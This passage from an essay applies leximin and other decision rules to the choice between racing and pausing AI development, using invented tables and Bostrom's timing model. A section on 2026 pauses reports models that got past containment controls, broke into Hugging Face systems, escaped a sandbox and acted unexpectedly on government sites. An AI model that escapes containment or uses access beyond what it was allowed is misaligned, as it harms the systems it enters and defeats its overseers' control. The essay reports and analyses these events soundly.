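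The tie between the worst outcomes is also easy to break. Extinction after a pause would probably come later, so people now alive would have had more years. Someone who gives those years any value should score extinction after a pause at 0.1 instead of 0, and leximin would then choose the pause at rank 1, whatever the other outcomes were. The following example assumes that the two extinctions are exactly equally bad.

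### An invented table

The numbers in this table are invented. They rate outcomes on a scale where extinction is 0 and don't reflect how likely the outcomes are. Neither Bostrom nor the other writers on AI discussed here use leximin.

| | Worst | Second-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 (extinction) | 10 (AI in control, with survivors) | 90 |
| Pause | 0 (extinction) | 11 (global dictatorship) | 60 |

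The best outcome of racing is better than that of pausing because the benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, arrive in time to help more people alive today.

Leximin chooses the pause because it is better by one unit at rank 2, although the race is better by 30 at rank 3. If we lower the 11 to 10, the outcomes at rank 2 tie, and leximin chooses the race because of the 30 units at rank 3. If we lower it to 9, leximin still chooses the race, which is then better at both ranks. So a world government that followed leximin would reverse its policy on AI if its advisers changed their minds slightly about how bad a dictatorship would be.

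Now exchange the two rows:

| | Worst | Second-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 11 | 60 |
| Pause | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Someone might choose these numbers if they think a hurried race would spoil the best possible future and a dictatorship would be slightly worse than an AI that leaves people alive. Leximin now chooses the race because it is one unit better at rank 2, even though it is 30 units worse at rank 3. The objection to leximin's choice of the pause in the first table applies to its choice of the race here for the same reason, so the objection favours neither policy.

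### Running the checks

Because the two tables differ only in their labels, we need to check only the first.

A difference of 1 decides the verdict, and the forgone gain is 30. This is about as lopsided as leximin's choice of (5, 6, 8) over (5, 5, 36) in Hubin's table.

The deciding difference is also far smaller than the plausible error in these estimates. Nobody has lived under a superintelligence or a world dictatorship, so even a careful forecaster could easily be wrong by 10 about either. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, there is about a 47% chance that the second-worst outcomes are in the opposite order, as with the reservoirs and the canal. For the best outcomes, the chance is about 2%. To be 95% sure of the order of the second-worst outcomes, we would need estimates with a standard deviation below about 0.43, on a scale that runs to 90.

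Moral disagreement can also move the entries by more than one unit. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. Someone who also counts future generations might give a much lower score to a dictatorship that could last thousands of years.

Only one of Rawls's three conditions, the lack of reliable probabilities, seems to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it. A chooser who hears all of them may well conclude that she has no reliable probabilities.

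But both policies guarantee only extinction, and nobody could be satisfied with that as a minimum. Even if we set extinction aside, so that the pause guarantees 11, which is life under a global dictatorship, the chooser would still have to care little about getting 60 or 90 instead, and to find 10 unacceptable but 11 acceptable. There could be a real threshold between 10 and 11, for example if people might one day overthrow the dictatorship but could never overthrow the AI. In that case the difference is surely worth more than one unit, and she should correct the table before applying any rule.

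With a tolerance of 2, the second-worst outcomes tie, and leximin chooses the race because its third-worst outcome is better by 30. Any tolerance above 1 and up to 30 gives the same result. But if the pause's second-worst outcome were 12, a tolerance of 2 would no longer produce a tie, and leximin would choose the pause again even though its third-worst outcome is worse by 30.

Rank weights put a limit on the trade. If the weights are 1, w and w² from worst to best, the pause's total minus the race's is

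(11w + 60w²) − (10w + 90w²) = w − 30w²

This is positive only if w is below 1/30, so the chooser picks the pause only if they think one unit at rank 2 matters more than 30 units at rank 3. Other replacements for leximin give the following results.

| Rule | Race | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 33.3 | 23.7 | Race |
| Rank weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 21 | 15.3 | Race |
| Sum of square roots | 12.6 | 11.1 | Race |
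| Smallest total shortfall below a floor of 20 | 30 | 29 | Pause |

The last rule agrees with leximin, as it did for the patient's treatments B and C.

These results are not an argument for racing in the real world, because the numbers are invented and every rule in the table counts extinction once under each policy, no matter how likely it is.

### How likely extinction is under each policy

If a giant asteroid were going to kill everyone whatever we did about AI, we could set that outcome aside, as the homeowner did with war when she was considering fire insurance. But the extinctions that worry writers on AI could happen in different states of the world depending on whether we race or pause. Racing might be fatal if researchers don't learn to control superintelligence in time, and pausing might be fatal if some other technology destroys humanity first. A chooser therefore can't ignore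 these extinctions and needs to know which is more likely.

Suppose that, under each policy, the two outcomes in which humanity survives are equally likely. Their average value is then 50 for racing and 35.5 for pausing. The expected values depend on the chance of extinction as follows.

| Chance of extinction if we race | Chance of extinction if we pause | Expected value of racing | Expected value of pausing | Better policy |
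|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 28.4 | Race |
| 40% | 10% | 30 | 32.0 | Pause |
| 60% | 10% | 20 | 32.0 | Pause |
| 10% | 40% | 45 | 21.3 | Race |

Leximin chooses the pause in every row.

The difference that decides leximin's verdict has very little effect on the expected value of racing. With a 20% chance of extinction, the race leads to its second-worst outcome 40% of the time, so raising that outcome's value from 10 to 11 adds only 0.4. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point, to 21%, has a larger effect, subtracting 0.5.

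Many people would say that even this understates the importance of extinction. On the invented scale, racing with a 20% chance of extinction has an expected value of 40, which is better than pausing with no chance of extinction. Someone who finds that absurd should give extinction a much lower score. If the score is −1,000, each percentage point of extinction risk lowers the expected value of racing by 10.5 units, and pausing has the higher expected value if the risk from pausing is below about 18.9%. But the two worst outcomes still tie, so leximin's verdict doesn't change.

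An analyst could try to represent the likelihoods by listing more states. If racing led to extinction in two states out of four and pausing in only one, the outcomes might be (0, 0, 10, 90) for racing and (0, 11, 11, 60) for pausing. Pausing would then win by 11 at rank 2, which seems a better reason for choosing it. But the analyst could as easily describe the states so that pausing, rather than racing, was fatal in two of them, and racing would win. As with the street trader's two descriptions of rain, the verdict would depend on how the analyst divided the states.

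Bostrom's calculations depend on the probability of extinction from the start. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it at once carries a probability x of killing everyone. It therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If we treat the 40 years as certain, the worst outcomes no longer tie, and maximin forbids the launch however small x is. Harsanyi's New Yorker had the same problem with the flight to Chicago.

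Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while researchers make AI safer. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

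| Chance of catastrophe now | Yearly reduction in that chance | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None |
| 50% | 1% | None |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years |

If safety improves very slowly, the benefit of waiting to launch AI is too small to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it improves quickly, the wait doesn't have to be long. Leximin can't take the speed of improvement into account, because every launch date has the same worst outcome as long as some risk of extinction remains.

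Bostrom measures only the expected lifespans of existing people, so he gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Someone who gave them much weight would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that choosing the best date overall would mean considering important factors that the paper leaves out.

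Bostrom's paper also shows that giving priority to the worst can support either a longer or a shorter delay, depending on whether the priority goes to bad outcomes or to badly off people. He first supposes that an extra year of life is worth less to someone who already has many years to look forward to. This makes people more cautious about gambling with the years they have, so the best delay generally becomes longer. He then considers giving more weight to people who are worse off, which shortens the best delay because the old and the sick have less to lose and may die before a safer launch.

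### Courses between racing and pausing

A table with two rows leaves out most of what developers and governments could do. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the danger depends on how people build it. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also thinks developers need to slow down, and proposes laws that include a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

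OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped and restarted some of its work in 2026. It first paused in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In that incident, models in a security test got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned by the Hugging Face incident and by early evidence that a coming model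 might reach its critical threshold for cyberattack skills.

OpenAI announced another pause in September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to Condon, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. On October 23 it announced that training had resumed and said it had tightened security and barred internet access, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

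A company can also slow down without stopping its training. In late September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns. The company had to balance the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against the danger of unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. This rule falls between racing and pausing, because a developer who followed it would train only while the evidence was good enough.

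These events show that short pauses are possible, but not that a worldwide pause would work or that a short one makes extinction less likely. One company temporarily stopped some of its work, and its competitors had no obligation to do the same. That September, President Trump said the United States would not slow down, because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

The kind of pause also affects the entries in the table. Bostrom thinks a pause by a single leading company is relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. It is therefore much less likely than an international ban to lead to a global dictatorship. But it may be too short to make much difference to safety, especially since he thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead. Someone who enters 11 for "pause" should say who is pausing, for how long, and who would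 enforce it.

The leading companies have also discussed limits that would slow everyone down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI to a certain level. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text in the first stage of training.

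Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but thought that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect what models gain from later reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

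Kaplan also thought that developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. And if only the first stage had a limit, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He therefore wanted companies to also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An intermediate course isn't necessarily safe, because a poorly chosen limit could leave most of the dangers of racing in place.

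Still, adding such courses to the table can change the decision completely. Suppose the choice is how many years to delay superintelligence. A short delay leaves too little time for safety work, and a very long one requires harsh enforcement, so the second-worst outcome is best somewhere in between. To use invented numbers again, suppose a delay of t years gives the second-worst outcome a value of 10 + 5.1t − 0.5t² and the best outcome a value of 90 − 3t. The race and the pause from the first table are then delays of 0 and 10 years.

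| Delay in years | Worst | Second-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 18.2 | 84 |
| 4 | 0 | 22.4 | 78 |
| 5 | 0 | 23 | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 22.6 | 72 |
| 8 | 0 | 18.8 | 66 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 60 |

Leximin selects a five-year delay from this table. Compared with racing, the delay gains 13 at rank 2 and loses 15 at rank 3, which many cautious people would accept. Compared with the ten-year pause, the delay is better at both ranks. The one-unit difference between racing and pausing no longer matters, because neither is a good choice.

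The objection can apply again when the options are closer together. If the delay can be any length, leximin selects 5.1 years, where the second-worst outcome is 23.005. Compared with a delay of five years, this gains 0.005 at rank 2 and gives up 0.3 at rank 3, or 60 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the alternative delay gets closer to 5.1 years, for the same reason as in the example of the tax on high earners. But the amounts are tiny, so a chooser who followed leximin here would lose little.

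With rank weights of 1, w and w², the best delay is 5.1 − 3w years. This matches leximin's choice when w is almost zero, and falls to 2.1 years when all the ranks have equal weight. People who disagree about how much priority to give bad outcomes would therefore differ by at most three years, whereas in the two-row table they had to choose between no delay and ten years. Their estimates of how each delay changes the chance of extinction, which these weights don't account for, could easily change the best delay by more than three years.
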